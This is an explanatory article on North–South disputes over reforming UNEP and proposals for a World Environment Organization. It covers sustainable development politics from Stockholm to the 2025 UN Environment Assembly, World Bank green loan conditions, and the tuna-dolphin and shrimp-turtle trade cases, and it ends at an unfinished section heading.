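# North–South politics of reforming international environmental institutions

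## What was the proposed World Environment Organization?

The World Environment Organization (WEO) is the general name for proposals to create a strong global body for environmental protection, with a standing like that of the World Health Organization (WHO) or the World Trade Organization (WTO). No such body exists. The United Nations instead has the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a smaller institution based in Nairobi, Kenya, that governments created in 1972. Governments have argued ever since over whether to strengthen, upgrade or replace UNEP. Much of the argument has been between richer industrialized countries (the North) and developing countries (the South), although neither side was ever united.

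The idea of a World Environment Organization is older than UNEP. The American diplomat George Kennan proposed an "International Environmental Agency" in April 1970. In *A World Environment Organization* (2002), the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz traced the idea from Kennan through a former prime minister of New Zealand, a UN panel on development finance and a head of the WTO. In *Reviewing Proposals for a World Environmental Organisation* (2002), the economists Lodefalk and Whalley counted 17 proposals. These differed widely in what the organization could do to a member government. Some would have just reorganized existing offices, while others were modelled on the WTO. The proposed voting rules ranged from unanimity to a two-thirds majority to parity between North and South.

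### A programme and a specialized agency

UNEP's founding document is resolution 2997, *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 15 December 1972 by 116 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. Governments agreed on a Governing Council of 58 states, a "small secretariat" funded from the UN's regular budget, and a voluntary Environment Fund to pay for programmes. They also told the Council to keep under review the costs that environmental measures might impose on developing countries, so UNEP's original mandate already included the worry behind many later objections. Charnovitz notes that, strictly speaking, the Assembly set up the Governing Council and not UNEP itself, because governments did not want a new agency.

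UNEP is a UN programme. It was established by a General Assembly resolution, has no treaty of its own and relies largely on voluntary contributions. A specialized agency, such as the WHO, has its own treaty, members and budget, and an agreement links it to the UN. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 15 specialized agencies.

The legal basis determines who can create and change the body. The General Assembly can create or alter a programme by resolution, but a specialized agency needs a treaty, which governments negotiate and then ratify one by one. Article 59 of the UN Charter provides for this, and governments used it in 1985 to turn the UN's industrial development body, UNIDO, from a part of the UN into a specialized agency. *Institutional reform of international environmental policy* (Biermann and Simonis, 2000) pointed out that such a treaty could take effect for its own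 members alone, even without China or the United States. No single government could therefore veto a new environment agency, though a large one could leave it short of money and influence by staying out.

UNEP and a specialized agency differ in membership because they have different legal bases. States take part in UNEP through their UN membership, although until 2012 only 58 at a time sat on its Governing Council. Africa, Asia and Latin America held 39 of those seats, which gave developing countries a comfortable majority even with Japan in the Asian group. A specialized agency includes only the states that ratify its treaty, and they can leave.

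The contrast is sharper on funding. Voluntary contributions make up about 95 percent of UNEP's income. Since 2002 UNEP has suggested how much each state should contribute to its Environment Fund, but states don't have to pay. According to UNEP's *Environment Fund* (2025), 94 states contributed in 2024, 59 of them in full, and the top 15 funders supplied more than 90 percent of the fund's income. All 15 were industrialized countries. The number of contributors rose to 106 in 2025, according to UNEP's *Annual Report 2025*, though UNEP's budget tightened that year.

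A specialized agency bills each member for an assessed contribution and also raises voluntary money. Many agencies follow the scale for the UN's regular budget, which takes national income into account and now assigns 22 percent to the United States, 20 percent to China and 6.9 percent to Japan. Under UNEP's arrangement, the South held most of the votes while the North provided most of the money, and a donor that disliked a decision could give less. In *Breaking the Environmental Law Logjam*, the American environmental lawyer Daniel Esty (2008) complained that UNEP was "often driven by donor desires" and that a project began if a country gave money. Compulsory dues would reduce donors' influence but not end it. The United States often falls into arrears even on the UN's regular budget, partly because it deliberately withholds money.

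Making UNEP a specialized agency would, by itself, change its authority least. UNEP can coordinate, review, advise and recommend, and its governing body reports to the General Assembly. A specialized agency answers to its own members and sets its own programme, but its treaty determines what it can require of them. The United Nations lists both the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which attaches conditions to its loans, and UN Tourism as specialized agencies. A developing country's government could therefore infer very little from the legal form alone about what a WEO could make the country do.

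Charnovitz favoured a WEO but doubted that a change of status would strengthen anything. He thought governments could strengthen UNEP whenever they liked, and could just as easily create a grander organization with no more money or power. He observed that the WTO dealt less with the International Labour Organization, a specialized agency nearby in Geneva, than with UNEP in Nairobi. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against the assumption that agency status brings influence.

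### Four models

Most of the proposals fit one of four models, or combine them.

| Model | What governments would set up | Nearest precedent | Hold over a developing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | UNEP as a specialized agency, the UN Environment Organization (UNEO) | WHO | Dues, reporting and publicity |
| Treaty umbrella | One organization over the existing environmental treaties | World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Slight if each treaty stays optional, heavy if membership requires all of them |
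| Enforcement body | A counterweight to the WTO that settles disputes | WTO | Adverse rulings, perhaps with trade measures behind them |
| Deal broker | A forum for buying and selling environmental commitments | None close | The terms of each deal, with money withheld for non-compliance |

France and the European Union backed the upgrade, which became the version governments discussed most. Its supporters usually pointed to the WHO, which has no power to punish a member. Biermann and Simonis described a similar organization in some detail. It could collect and publish information on each member's environmental policy, including how far the member had kept its treaty promises. It would therefore publicize a poor country's record but not penalize the country. They relied on research into Europe's clean-air agreements, where open comparison between countries had prompted political action in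 those that lagged.

Biermann and Simonis also wanted the new agency to absorb the Global Environment Facility, the main fund through which industrialized countries pay for environmental projects in developing ones. The agency would decide by double majority, which requires a majority among developing countries and another among industrialized ones. The fund that helps developing countries stop using ozone-destroying chemicals already follows this rule. Biermann and Simonis thought most developing countries would reject a purely environmental organization, so they put "Development" in its name.

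A UNEO would not automatically bring any of this. Ambassadors Berruga of Mexico and Maurer of Switzerland chaired General Assembly consultations. In *Talking points IEG, February 2007*, Berruga and Maurer (2007) were still asking whether governments wanted voluntary, assessed or mixed funding, and why a new institution would carry out decisions that the old ones had not.

The best-known support for the treaty umbrella came in June 1997, when Helmut Kohl of Germany, Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, Thabo Mbeki of South Africa and Goh Chok Tong of Singapore called for a "global environmental umbrella organization" with UNEP as a major pillar. Three of the four represented developing countries. They were concerned about fragmentation, because governments had signed hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own secretariats and meetings.

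An umbrella organization would bind developing countries more if they could not choose which of its treaties to join. When Charnovitz wrote, WIPO oversaw 21 treaties, did not require members to join any particular one, and had no system for reviewing whether they carried them out. An environmental umbrella of that kind would add few duties. The WTO's founders, by contrast, made accepting a whole package of trade agreements a condition of membership. An environmental version could require a government to ratify a treaty on chemicals, for example, in order to join. Biermann and Simonis doubted that any government would value membership that much. Charnovitz also warned against bringing too much under one organization, since the separate treaties had been unusually inventive, possibly because they were separate.

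Esty's proposal came out of a dispute over trade in the early 1990s, when environmentalists feared that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system on which governments built the WTO, would override national environmental laws. He argued that the environment needed a comparably powerful institution, which in 1994 he named the Global Environmental Organization. The trade model was attractive for its procedure, in which one government accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel of experts hears the case, and the panel's decision is in practice binding.

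When Esty restated his proposal in 2008, he wanted to dismantle UNEP and replace it with a lean, largely "virtual" organization that had a forum for settling disputes. He praised the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, for combining subsidies to poorer countries with trade measures against states that failed to join or comply. He also made common but differentiated responsibilities a founding principle, meaning that all states share a duty to protect the environment but those that caused more damage and can pay more must do more. According to Lodefalk and Whalley's survey, the organization he proposed in 1994 would have made decisions unanimously. The proposal was milder than the label "enforcement body" suggests, though governments that lost disputes might still have considered it harsh.

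Biermann and Simonis gave the main argument against any version with "sharp teeth" for enforcement. Many environmental obligations are vague and harder to measure than a tariff, so panels would have less to judge. Powerful states would not submit to rulings, so enforcement would work only against developing countries, which would respond by staying out or bargaining the standards down. In trade, for example, losing access to the American or European market can ruin a small exporter, which has no comparable threat to make in return.

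Some Southern governments, however, supported giving an international environmental body strong powers. In the Hague Declaration of 1989, 24 countries called for an authority that could act to protect the atmosphere without unanimous consent. Brazil and India signed, alongside Canada, Germany and Japan. France was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to sign.

The deal broker differs most from the other proposals. In *A World Environmental Organization?*, the economists Whalley and Zissimos (2000) proposed a body that would help countries sell commitments, such as keeping a forest standing, and would hold the buyers' money until someone had checked the result. A government could turn down any deal, but one that badly needed the money would be less free to do so. Whalley and Zissimos accepted that developing countries might fear a new source of pressure like the World Bank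 and the IMF.

An objection to one of these models may not apply to another. Fear of sanctions is a reason to oppose Esty's organization, but it is barely relevant to a UNEO with the powers of the WHO. Concern about who controls the money applies to almost all of the models.

### North, South and the G77

North and South are political rather than geographic groupings, so Australia and New Zealand belong to the North. The South's main negotiating coalition at the UN is the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 developing countries founded on 15 June 1964 at the end of a UN trade conference in Geneva. It kept the name as it grew to 134 members, around two-thirds of UN member states. The chair speaks for the whole group and rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The G77 also has a liaison office in Nairobi for dealing with UNEP. China does not regard itself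 as a member but joins the group's statements, which is why the usual phrase is "the G77 and China".

Income does not settle who belongs. Singapore, as Biermann and Simonis noted, was richer per person than many industrialized countries and still sat with the G77. Members share an interest in bargaining together on trade, finance and development. On the environment their interests pull apart:

- Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia earn their living from fuels that a strong climate policy would curb.
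- Small island states such as Vanuatu and the Maldives face rising seas, and gain from strict limits on everyone's emissions, including those of other developing countries.
- Large emerging economies such as India and Brazil have growing industries to protect and enough weight to bargain for themselves. They are also the countries from which the North most wants commitments. Esty, for one, wanted China and India to slow the growth of their emissions.
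- Many African states depend more on aid, put drought and land degradation high on their list, and have a particular attachment to UNEP because it sits in Nairobi.

A joint G77 position therefore tends to settle on what nearly all members can accept, such as a demand for more money, and a statement from the chair can hide much disagreement. These are also tendencies rather than fixed positions. Brazil, for example, joined both the 1989 and the 1997 calls for a stronger body.

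### Main dates, 1972 to 2014

- **June 1972:** Governments meet in Stockholm for the UN Conference on the Human Environment.
- **December 1972:** The General Assembly creates UNEP as a UN programme.
- **June 1992:** The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro leaves UNEP a programme and calls for a separate Commission on Sustainable Development.
- **June 1997:** The leaders of Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa propose an umbrella organization.
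- **1999:** The General Assembly approves a yearly global forum of environment ministers.
- **2002:** UNEP's Governing Council adopts the voluntary scale of contributions. The World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg ends without a new agency.
- **2005:** A UN summit asks the General Assembly to explore a more coherent framework for environmental work.
- **February 2007:** In Paris, 46 countries support a French call for a UNEO. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia do not.
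- **June 2012:** The Rio+20 conference opens UNEP's governing body to every UN member but keeps UNEP a programme.
- **June 2014:** The new governing body, the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA), meets for the first time, in Nairobi.

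## Why did developing countries insist on sustainable development?

Sustainable development means development that meets people's present needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. A UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland made the phrase famous in 1987, but developing countries had been making the underlying argument since before UNEP existed. They argued that their environmental problems came largely from poverty. They later concluded from this that no institution should govern the environment separately from development. The evidence is much better for the claim about poverty than for the one about institutions.

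### Founex and Stockholm

Sweden proposed the 1972 Stockholm conference because it was worried about pollution. Kaniaru, a Kenyan diplomat at the time, recalled in *The Stockholm Conference and the Birth of the United Nations Environment Programme* that developing countries found this focus too narrow and feared it would hold back their industries. They also wanted assurances of extra money and technical help before they would attend. Maurice Strong, the Canadian who ran the conference, responded by bringing 27 experts to Founex, near Geneva, in June 1971. Gamani Corea of Ceylon's central bank chaired the panel, which included economists and planners from both North and South.

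The panel's report is an annex to the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971). The experts separated the environmental problems of poverty, such as unsafe water, bad housing and disease, from the damage done by factories, dams, pesticides and growing cities. They argued that development was mainly a cause of environmental problems in rich countries but "essentially a cure" for them in poor ones.

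Developing countries did not consider every kind of growth acceptable. High growth rates had often come with more unemployment and inequality, and badly planned development could harm poor countries as it had harmed rich ones. The panel wanted each country to make its own choice where growth and the environment conflicted.

The main UN paper added the economic argument that a poor country that diverted money from development to conservation might end up with less to spend on its environment later. The paper also listed what developing countries feared from the North: environmental standards that shut out their exports, recycling that reduced demand for their raw materials, more expensive machinery, and aid budgets diverted to cleaning up at home. It conceded that some of these worries might be "no more than the inherent fears of the weak". It also suggested that developing countries might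 gain industries that had become expensive to run cleanly in the North, but warned against importing pollution with them.

The United Nations (1972) proclaimed at Stockholm that under-development caused most environmental problems in developing countries. Principle 9 of the declaration calls for faster development, with substantial financial and technological assistance. According to Principle 23, standards suited to the most advanced countries may impose unwarranted social costs on poorer ones. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, asked the conference whether poverty and need were not the greatest polluters. Kaniaru, like many people, remembers her question as a statement that poverty was the worst form of pollution.

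Under Principle 21, states have the "sovereign right to exploit their own resources" under their own environmental policies, and a responsibility to ensure that activities under their control do not damage other states or areas beyond national borders. The right to exploit resources mattered a great deal to many developing countries because they had only recently become independent, and foreign companies often still ran their mines and oilfields.

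The duty to prevent damage has since become firmer. The international lawyer Handl (2012) noted in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)* that the International Court of Justice now treats it as binding on all states, which must take due care to prevent harm. A world environment body could therefore deal with cross-border pollution without denying any state's sovereignty. Forests are harder to deal with because a forest lies inside one country, but clearing it adds carbon to the atmosphere that all countries share.

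Sovereignty also divided the South. A draft principle at Stockholm would have required states to inform other states in advance about activities that might harm them. Brazil, which was planning large dams upstream of Argentina, objected, and a working group dropped the text. According to Handl, the General Assembly implicitly affirmed the duty later that year.

### What each side gained at Rio

For the 1992 Earth Summit, some lawyers and governments wanted an "Earth Charter", a solemn statement of environmental rights and duties. The G77 rejected the proposed text because it put the environment above development. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the preparatory talks, forced a compromise, and governments adopted it unchanged as the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Many of its 27 principles pair something the South wanted with something the North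 wanted.

| Subject | Gain for the South | Gain for the North |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | States may exploit them under their own "developmental" as well as environmental policies (Principle 2) | The duty not to damage other states stays as it was in 1972 (Principle 2) |
| Development | A right to development (Principle 3), with ending poverty as an indispensable requirement (Principle 5) | Environmental protection becomes an integral part of development (Principle 4) |
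| National law | Standards may vary with a country's circumstances (Principle 11) | Every state must enact effective environmental laws (Principle 11) |
| Uncertain dangers | States take precautions according to their capabilities (Principle 15) | Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against serious threats (Principle 15) |
| Risky projects | A national authority makes the decision (Principle 17) | States must assess the impact (Principle 17), and warn and consult neighbours (Principle 19) |

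The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, called the result a "very delicate balance". Only the United States wanted to reopen it. It had no support, so it filed written reservations instead, including one against the right to development.

### Principle 7, clause by clause

In Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, governments agreed on common but differentiated responsibilities. Much of the later argument comes from how its three sentences relate to each other.

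- "States shall cooperate in a spirit of global partnership" to protect and restore the Earth's ecosystem. This is the common part. No country is exempt, however poor.
- "In view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation" gives the reason for treating states differently, which is how much damage each has caused. The clause does not mention wealth.
- "States have common but differentiated responsibilities" states the rule. It gives no list of countries, no formula and no date at which a growing economy should take on more.
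- The developed countries "acknowledge the responsibility that they bear" in the pursuit of sustainable development. The wording looks forward, and it stops short of accepting liability for past damage.
- Two grounds for that acknowledgement follow: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the "technologies and financial resources they command". Ability to pay enters only here, and only for developed countries.

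Governments could interpret Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration in different ways. *International Environmental Governance* (Chee and Khor 2001), a paper that the Malaysia-based Third World Network wrote for the G77's chair, took it to recognize that developed countries were primarily responsible for causing the environmental crisis. The paper concluded that the North should bear most of the cost of adjustment. The United States stated for the record that it did not accept any interpretation that created international liabilities or reduced developing countries' own legal responsibilities.

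Handl thought it unclear whether being a developing country lowers a state's obligations. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered a similar question by looking at what a given state was capable of, without giving special weight to its status as a developing country. That approach would protect Malawi more than China, so large emerging economies might prefer the 1992 wording, which ties differences in obligations to past damage.

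Principle 7 gives no reason to oppose a world environment organization, and Esty even wanted to base his proposed organization on it. Opponents of such a body therefore needed another argument.

### The three pillars

Diplomats described sustainable development as resting on economic, social and environmental pillars. In *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Bilour (2007), a Pakistani senator speaking for the whole group, told the General Assembly that progress on the environmental pillar should come with "simultaneous progress on the economic and social pillars". If the pillars are equal, an organization with its own treaty, dues and ministers for the environment alone would raise the environmental pillar above the others. Countries whose main concern was poverty would see the UN's attention and money move away from it.

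But the three pillars of sustainable development were already unequal, and the environmental one was weaker. In *International Environmental Governance for the 21st Century*, Simon (2011), a researcher at a German foreign-policy institute, called it the least well managed of the three. UNEP had a budget of $406 million for 2008 and 2009 together, while the UN Development Programme received more than $4.1 billion in 2008 alone. The economic pillar also had the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO. On these figures, a stronger environment body would have brought the pillars closer to balance.

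Chee and Khor argued that votes at the World Bank and the IMF depend on financial shares, which favours rich countries, and that developing countries did not yet participate fully in the WTO. The South was therefore subject to powerful economic institutions but controlled few of them. This is a fair complaint about the IMF but a much weaker reason for keeping UNEP small. Chee and Khor themselves wanted UNEP strengthened, and pointed out that the South would suffer most from environmental damage. They also wanted any reform to be based on sustainable development and to make clear who would hold power in a new body.

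China, Brazil and India each made the argument differently. On 18 January 2007, the EU used General Assembly consultations to press for turning UNEP into a UNEO (IISD 2007). Five days later, China's delegation replied that it supported better coordination and a stronger UNEP, but that "the environmental question is at heart a question of development" (quoted in Simon). It therefore wanted reform to take place within the UN's wider economic and social reform. In another statement, China wanted the Commission on Sustainable Development and the UN's Economic and Social Council to lead.

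Simon also reports that China had made clear it would never endorse an institution designed to monitor national environmental policies. China therefore had two reasons to prefer a modest UNEP, and its public statement emphasized the more respectable one. Simon's account suggests that China would have rejected strong monitoring even by a body with "development" in its name.

Brazil used the same framing to ask for a larger institution than UNEP. It had opposed a UNEO in 2006, but in 2007 it proposed an umbrella organization for both the environment and sustainable development. Simon thought this constructive and suggested combining it with the European plan. Under the combined plan, the umbrella organization would coordinate UN bodies and give them political guidance, and a UNEO would be the hub for environmental treaties.

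India was more cautious. In Dubai in February 2006, it opposed both a UNEO and a seat for every UN member on UNEP's Governing Council, as did the United States, Australia, Russia and Brazil. The pillar argument might explain India's opposition to a UNEO, but it doesn't easily explain its opposition to universal membership, which would have given more poor countries a voice. Perhaps India had less to gain from universal membership because it could usually expect one of the 58 seats.

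### The "green economy" dispute

Before the Rio+20 conference in 2012, the disagreement shifted to the term "green economy". UNEP had promoted the idea since 2008 as a way to raise living standards while reducing environmental damage. Many G77 governments suspected that it would replace sustainable development, and that the social pillar and Principle 7 would disappear with the older phrase. The General Assembly had already worded the conference theme cautiously, as "green economy in the context of sustainable development and poverty eradication". G77 negotiators went through the draft line by line to keep those qualifying words.

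China said it was worried that governments would use the green economy as an excuse for new trade barriers or attach "green strings" to aid. Governments addressed both concerns in the final document, *The Future We Want*. They described the green economy as one of the important tools available and said it "should not be a rigid set of rules". They agreed that green economy policies should respect each country's sovereignty over its natural resources and avoid unwarranted conditions on aid and disguised trade restrictions.

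The North gave up little by agreeing to this, since much of it repeated the 1992 declaration. The EU was more disappointed that the conference did not adopt its proposal for a green economy roadmap with goals and deadlines. Southern governments were also divided over the green economy. President Evo Morales of Bolivia called it a new colonialism, while Ethiopia had published its own green economy strategy the year before.

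### An old economic demand, or a way to dilute environmental policy?

Najam (1996), in *Developing Countries and the Politics of Sustainable Development*, saw developing countries' insistence on sustainable development as a continuation of an earlier campaign. In 1974 the G77 got the UN General Assembly to adopt a call for a New International Economic Order. The G77 wanted fairer prices for raw materials, control over natural resources and foreign companies, easier access to technology, and more say in international finance. The North conceded little. Najam argued that the South then pursued these unmet demands through a "New International Environmental Order".

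The Stockholm Declaration supports his argument. Principle 10 calls stable commodity prices essential to environmental management, which would be unusual in a purely environmental text. But Stockholm came two years before the 1974 campaign. Developing countries were already making economic demands in environmental talks, as they had elsewhere since founding the G77, so they did not simply carry a defeated programme into a new field.

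This continuity doesn't make the environmental concern insincere. Unsafe water kills people even in countries whose governments also want a better price for copper. Najam also wanted the South to change its approach, and advised it to "stop feeling angry at the North", pursue interests instead of fixed positions, and clean up at home. Simon later found that China, Brazil and many other developing countries came to value effective environmental policy more during the 2000s.

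Critics of the sustainable development framing argue that it dilutes environmental action. Handl observed that governments frequently invoke the right to development as a counterweight to conservation. The pillar argument makes this easy, because if environmental progress must wait for simultaneous progress on poverty, trade and debt, any government can always delay an environmental decision by pointing to a lack of progress on one of those issues.

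The charge of dilution is only partly right about the texts, though. The Rio Declaration covers development more than the Stockholm Declaration does, but it also sets stricter environmental duties. It uses mandatory language for the duty to inform neighbours, which Brazil had kept out of the Stockholm Declaration in 1972, and for impact assessment and precaution. The sustainable development framing probably made those duties easier for developing countries to accept, and without Founex some of them might not have come to Stockholm. Dilution is a more serious problem in institutions, which have to choose priorities and spend money.

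### What the Commission on Sustainable Development achieved

The Commission on Sustainable Development is the nearest thing to a test. Governments created it after the Rio summit to follow up on the promises made there, and it was supposed to treat environment and development together, as the South had asked. It had 53 member states and first met in 1993. It had no fund for projects and no power over other organizations.

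The Commission on Sustainable Development did some useful work. In 1995 it set up an intergovernmental panel on forests, which led to the permanent UN Forum on Forests. It also gave businesses, scientists and campaign groups an unusually large role in UN meetings. In 2007 the EU recommended the commission's experience with partnerships as a model for environmental work.

The Commission has a poor record on its central task, and some of the harshest criticism comes from the South. Chee and Khor complained in 2001 that it had not properly integrated development into its substantive work. Finance had fallen short of the promises made at Rio, and the decisions that mattered most to poor economies were still being made at the IMF and the WTO. They proposed that the Commission review those bodies' policies every year and that ministers other than environment ministers take part, but neither change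 would have given the Commission any authority over the IMF.

In May 2007 the Commission finished two years of work on energy, industrial development, air pollution and climate change without an agreement. Bilour expressed the G77's disappointment but still called the Commission "uniquely placed" to guide and review policy. The EU and Switzerland shared responsibility with the South for this failure, because they rejected the chair's final text as too weak. The 2011 session also ended without an agreed outcome. At Rio+20 governments decided to replace the Commission with a High-level Political Forum, and the Commission last met in September 2013.

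This counts against the institutional half of the Southern argument. Putting environment and development under one mandate did not by itself bring money, finance ministers or influence over trade. The same record gives less support to the case for an environment-only agency, because the Commission was so weak that it might have failed under almost any mandate. The pillar argument helped to justify limiting the environmental pillar, but the Commission did little to strengthen the economic and social ones.

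### The framing in UNEA since 2025

The same vocabulary still shapes debate in the UN Environment Assembly. At the December 2025 session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), the African Group, the Latin American and Caribbean Group and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) called on the Assembly to acknowledge common but differentiated responsibilities. At the close, the African Group regretted how little the principle appeared in the results. African states also objected to sharing technology "on mutually agreed terms", a condition they thought weakened earlier commitments.

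Delegations disagreed about the basis for treating countries differently. Some wanted to direct support to "countries with significant capacity constraints" instead of developing countries, which would have been close to the seabed chamber's approach of considering what a state can do rather than which group it belongs to. Developing countries strongly opposed this. In a resolution on seaweed blooms, delegates settled on "affected developing countries". During talks on chemicals, some delegates went further and proposed that developed countries take full responsibility for hazardous waste exported to, or even generated in, developing countries.

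Countries that defend the principle of differentiated responsibilities no longer always support sustainable development. Argentina noted that references to differentiated responsibilities were missing and, in the same statement, dissociated itself from references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The United States rejected every resolution and decision, as well as the ministerial declaration. Small island states had other complaints, and Fiji protested that the countries hit hardest had to work harder each year just to keep language that had once been uncontroversial.

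In January 2026, delegates from Africa and Latin America nevertheless told the environmental news site Dialogue Earth that the agreements were a "victory". The Assembly next meets in December 2027. Until then, UNEP is working under a programme that assigns it leadership on "the environmental dimension of sustainable development".

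## Were fears of green conditions and trade barriers justified?

Developing countries had two economic fears about a world environment body. One was green conditionality, making aid, loans or market access depend on environmental policies that the lender or importer chooses. The other was green protectionism, trade barriers that shield domestic producers and that governments justify on environmental grounds. Both fears had a real basis, but the World Bank attached the conditions, and the United States and the European Union set up the best-known barriers, without any world environment organization.

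### Environmental conditions on World Bank loans

In 1985 the World Bank stopped payments over environmental damage for the first time. It had lent Brazil money for Polonoroeste, a programme to build a road and farm settlements in the western Amazon, but Brazil had not protected forests and indigenous land as agreed. Payments resumed later that year. In 1987 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, set up a central environment department, and environmental demands soon became routine.

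From 1989, the World Bank required governments to assess the likely environmental damage before it would lend for projects such as dams or highways. It attached other environmental conditions to adjustment loans, which pay a government for changing its laws, taxes or prices. Around 1990, donors also told the Bank's poorest borrowers to write national environmental action plans.

Jeremy Warford and colleagues reviewed the World Bank's adjustment lending in 1994 and found that more than half of a sample of loans from 1988 to 1992 included an environmental goal or condition, up from little more than a third in earlier years. This share may overstate the pressure on borrowers, because it counts a promise to write a report the same as a demand to rewrite a forest law.

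The conditions had limited success, and India was the clearest example of a government refusing them. In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. An independent review in 1992 found that India had not met its commitments on resettlement and the environment, and the Bank set new targets. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan, and it later finished the dam with its own money. The main reform was at the Bank, which created an Inspection Panel that year to hear complaints from people its projects had harmed.

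Poorer borrowers could not walk away so easily. *The Right Conditions* (2000), by Frances Seymour and Navroz Dubash of the World Resources Institute, examined loan conditions on forest policy in Cameroon, Indonesia, Kenya and Papua New Guinea. It found that outside pressure could speed up a reform that some local officials or campaigners already wanted, but could not replace their support. In the same year, David Dollar and Jakob Svensson similarly found that, for adjustment loans in general, domestic politics predicted whether a reform succeeded, while factors the Bank controlled, such as the number of conditions, did not.

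Lenders' demands could also have conflicting environmental effects. In Indonesia's rescue programme of January 1998, the IMF wanted the government to break up a plywood cartel, a step that might have reduced timber waste. It also wanted lower taxes on log exports and more foreign investment in palm oil plantations, both of which could encourage forest clearing. A developing country could reasonably doubt that its creditors had a coherent environmental policy to impose.

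The South was right to expect conditions and had good reason to resent them, but the conditions had less effect than either supporters or critics expected. The IMF has since added more conditions through its Resilience and Sustainability Trust, created in 2022, which releases long-term loans as governments carry out agreed reforms, many of them on climate.

A UNEO with the powers of the WHO would have made no loans, so it could not have attached green conditions to them. The fear of such conditions makes more sense for a WEO that handled money, though under the double majority that Biermann and Simonis proposed, developing countries could have blocked any condition they disliked. A WEO could also have led to green conditions indirectly. If it had published reports on each country's environmental record, the World Bank could have made a good report a condition of its own loans. China's refusal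 to accept monitoring of national policies would be a sensible precaution against that.

### Tuna and dolphins

The fear of trade barriers became much more concrete in 1990, when the United States banned tuna from Mexico. In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Fishing boats caught the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets, and many dolphins drowned. American law limited how many dolphins American boats could kill and barred tuna from any country whose fleet killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. The government was slow to apply this rule to Mexico and did so only after an environmental group, the Earth Island Institute, won a court order.

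Mexico complained under the GATT, and a panel ruled in its favour in September 1991. The panel's reasoning had three main steps:

1. GATT members may not ban imports unless an exception applies.
2. The exceptions for protecting animals and conserving natural resources did not extend to animals outside the importing country's territory. Otherwise any member could dictate the conservation policies of the others.
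3. The American limit was also unpredictable, because it depended on how many dolphins American boats killed in the same period. Mexican crews could not know in advance what they had to achieve.

The panel allowed the United States to keep its "dolphin safe" label, since shoppers could decide for themselves whether to buy unlabelled tuna.

Mexico won its GATT case but did not regain access to the US tuna market. A GATT ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser, and Mexico did not press the matter because it was negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States. The European Community won a second case in 1994, over a related ban on tuna from countries that resold it, but the United States blocked that ruling too.

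Governments made more progress by negotiating. In 1992 the main fishing countries, including Mexico and the United States, agreed to limit dolphin deaths for each boat and put observers on board, and in 1998 they made the agreement a treaty. Recorded dolphin deaths fell from more than 130,000 in 1986 to about 3,600 in 1993 and under 2,000 in 1998. The United States lifted its ban on Mexican tuna in 2000.

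It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to this. Deaths were already falling before the 1992 agreement, and the threat of losing the American market gave Mexico a reason to sign. At a WTO meeting in 1999, the International Fund for Animal Welfare argued that unilateral action had prompted environmental progress, and the tuna case is decent evidence for that. But the case also shows why exporters objected. Mexico had to change its fishing before it could sell its tuna in the United States, even though the panel had ruled in its favor. Litigation over the label then lasted another decade, until the United States won in 2018.

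### Shrimp and turtles

The second dispute began under the GATT's successor, the WTO, whose rulings take effect unless every member rejects them. The United States required its shrimp boats to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, which are metal grids with an escape hatch for sea turtles. Under a 1989 law, it banned imports of wild shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles comparably. At first it applied the law only to the Caribbean and western Atlantic, where countries had three years to adapt. Another Earth Island lawsuit forced the government to apply it worldwide from May 1996, which gave Asian exporters about four months to adapt.

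India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the US import ban at the WTO. A panel ruled for them in May 1998, on the broad ground that bans of this kind threatened the whole trading system. In October the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, also ruled against the United States, but on the narrower ground of how it had applied the ban. The complainants found this ruling less welcome because it held that sea turtles were an "exhaustible natural resource", although governments had mainly had minerals in mind when they wrote the phrase in 1947. A country could therefore restrict imports to protect turtles, even ones that spent much of their lives elsewhere.

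| What the Appellate Body objected to | What the United States did next |
|---|---|
| It demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions | It accepted programmes that were comparable in effectiveness |
| It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort with the complainants | It joined talks on an Indian Ocean and South-East Asian agreement, which governments concluded in 2001 |
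| Asian exporters had far less time and help than Caribbean ones | It offered training in the use of the devices |
| Countries that it refused to certify got no hearing, written reasons or appeal | It gave notice and reasons, and a chance to respond |

The import ban stayed in place. Malaysia challenged it again and lost in 2001, when the Appellate Body found that the United States could keep the ban as long as it continued negotiating in good faith.

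Developing countries gained a good deal from this procedurally, because an importer now had to consult them, consider their circumstances and treat them alike. But they lost on the main point, because the WTO had accepted that a government could make access to its market depend on another country's conservation policy.

The Geneva journalist Raghavan reports in *Environment symposium or promoting new trade round?* that India's delegation was "enormously concerned" about the Appellate Body's method of interpretation. India argued that only member governments had the authority to reinterpret the exceptions. It also complained that rich countries relied on the exception for natural resources because the one for animal life had a stricter test, which required a trade measure to be "necessary".

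### Why Ruggiero's proposal caused alarm

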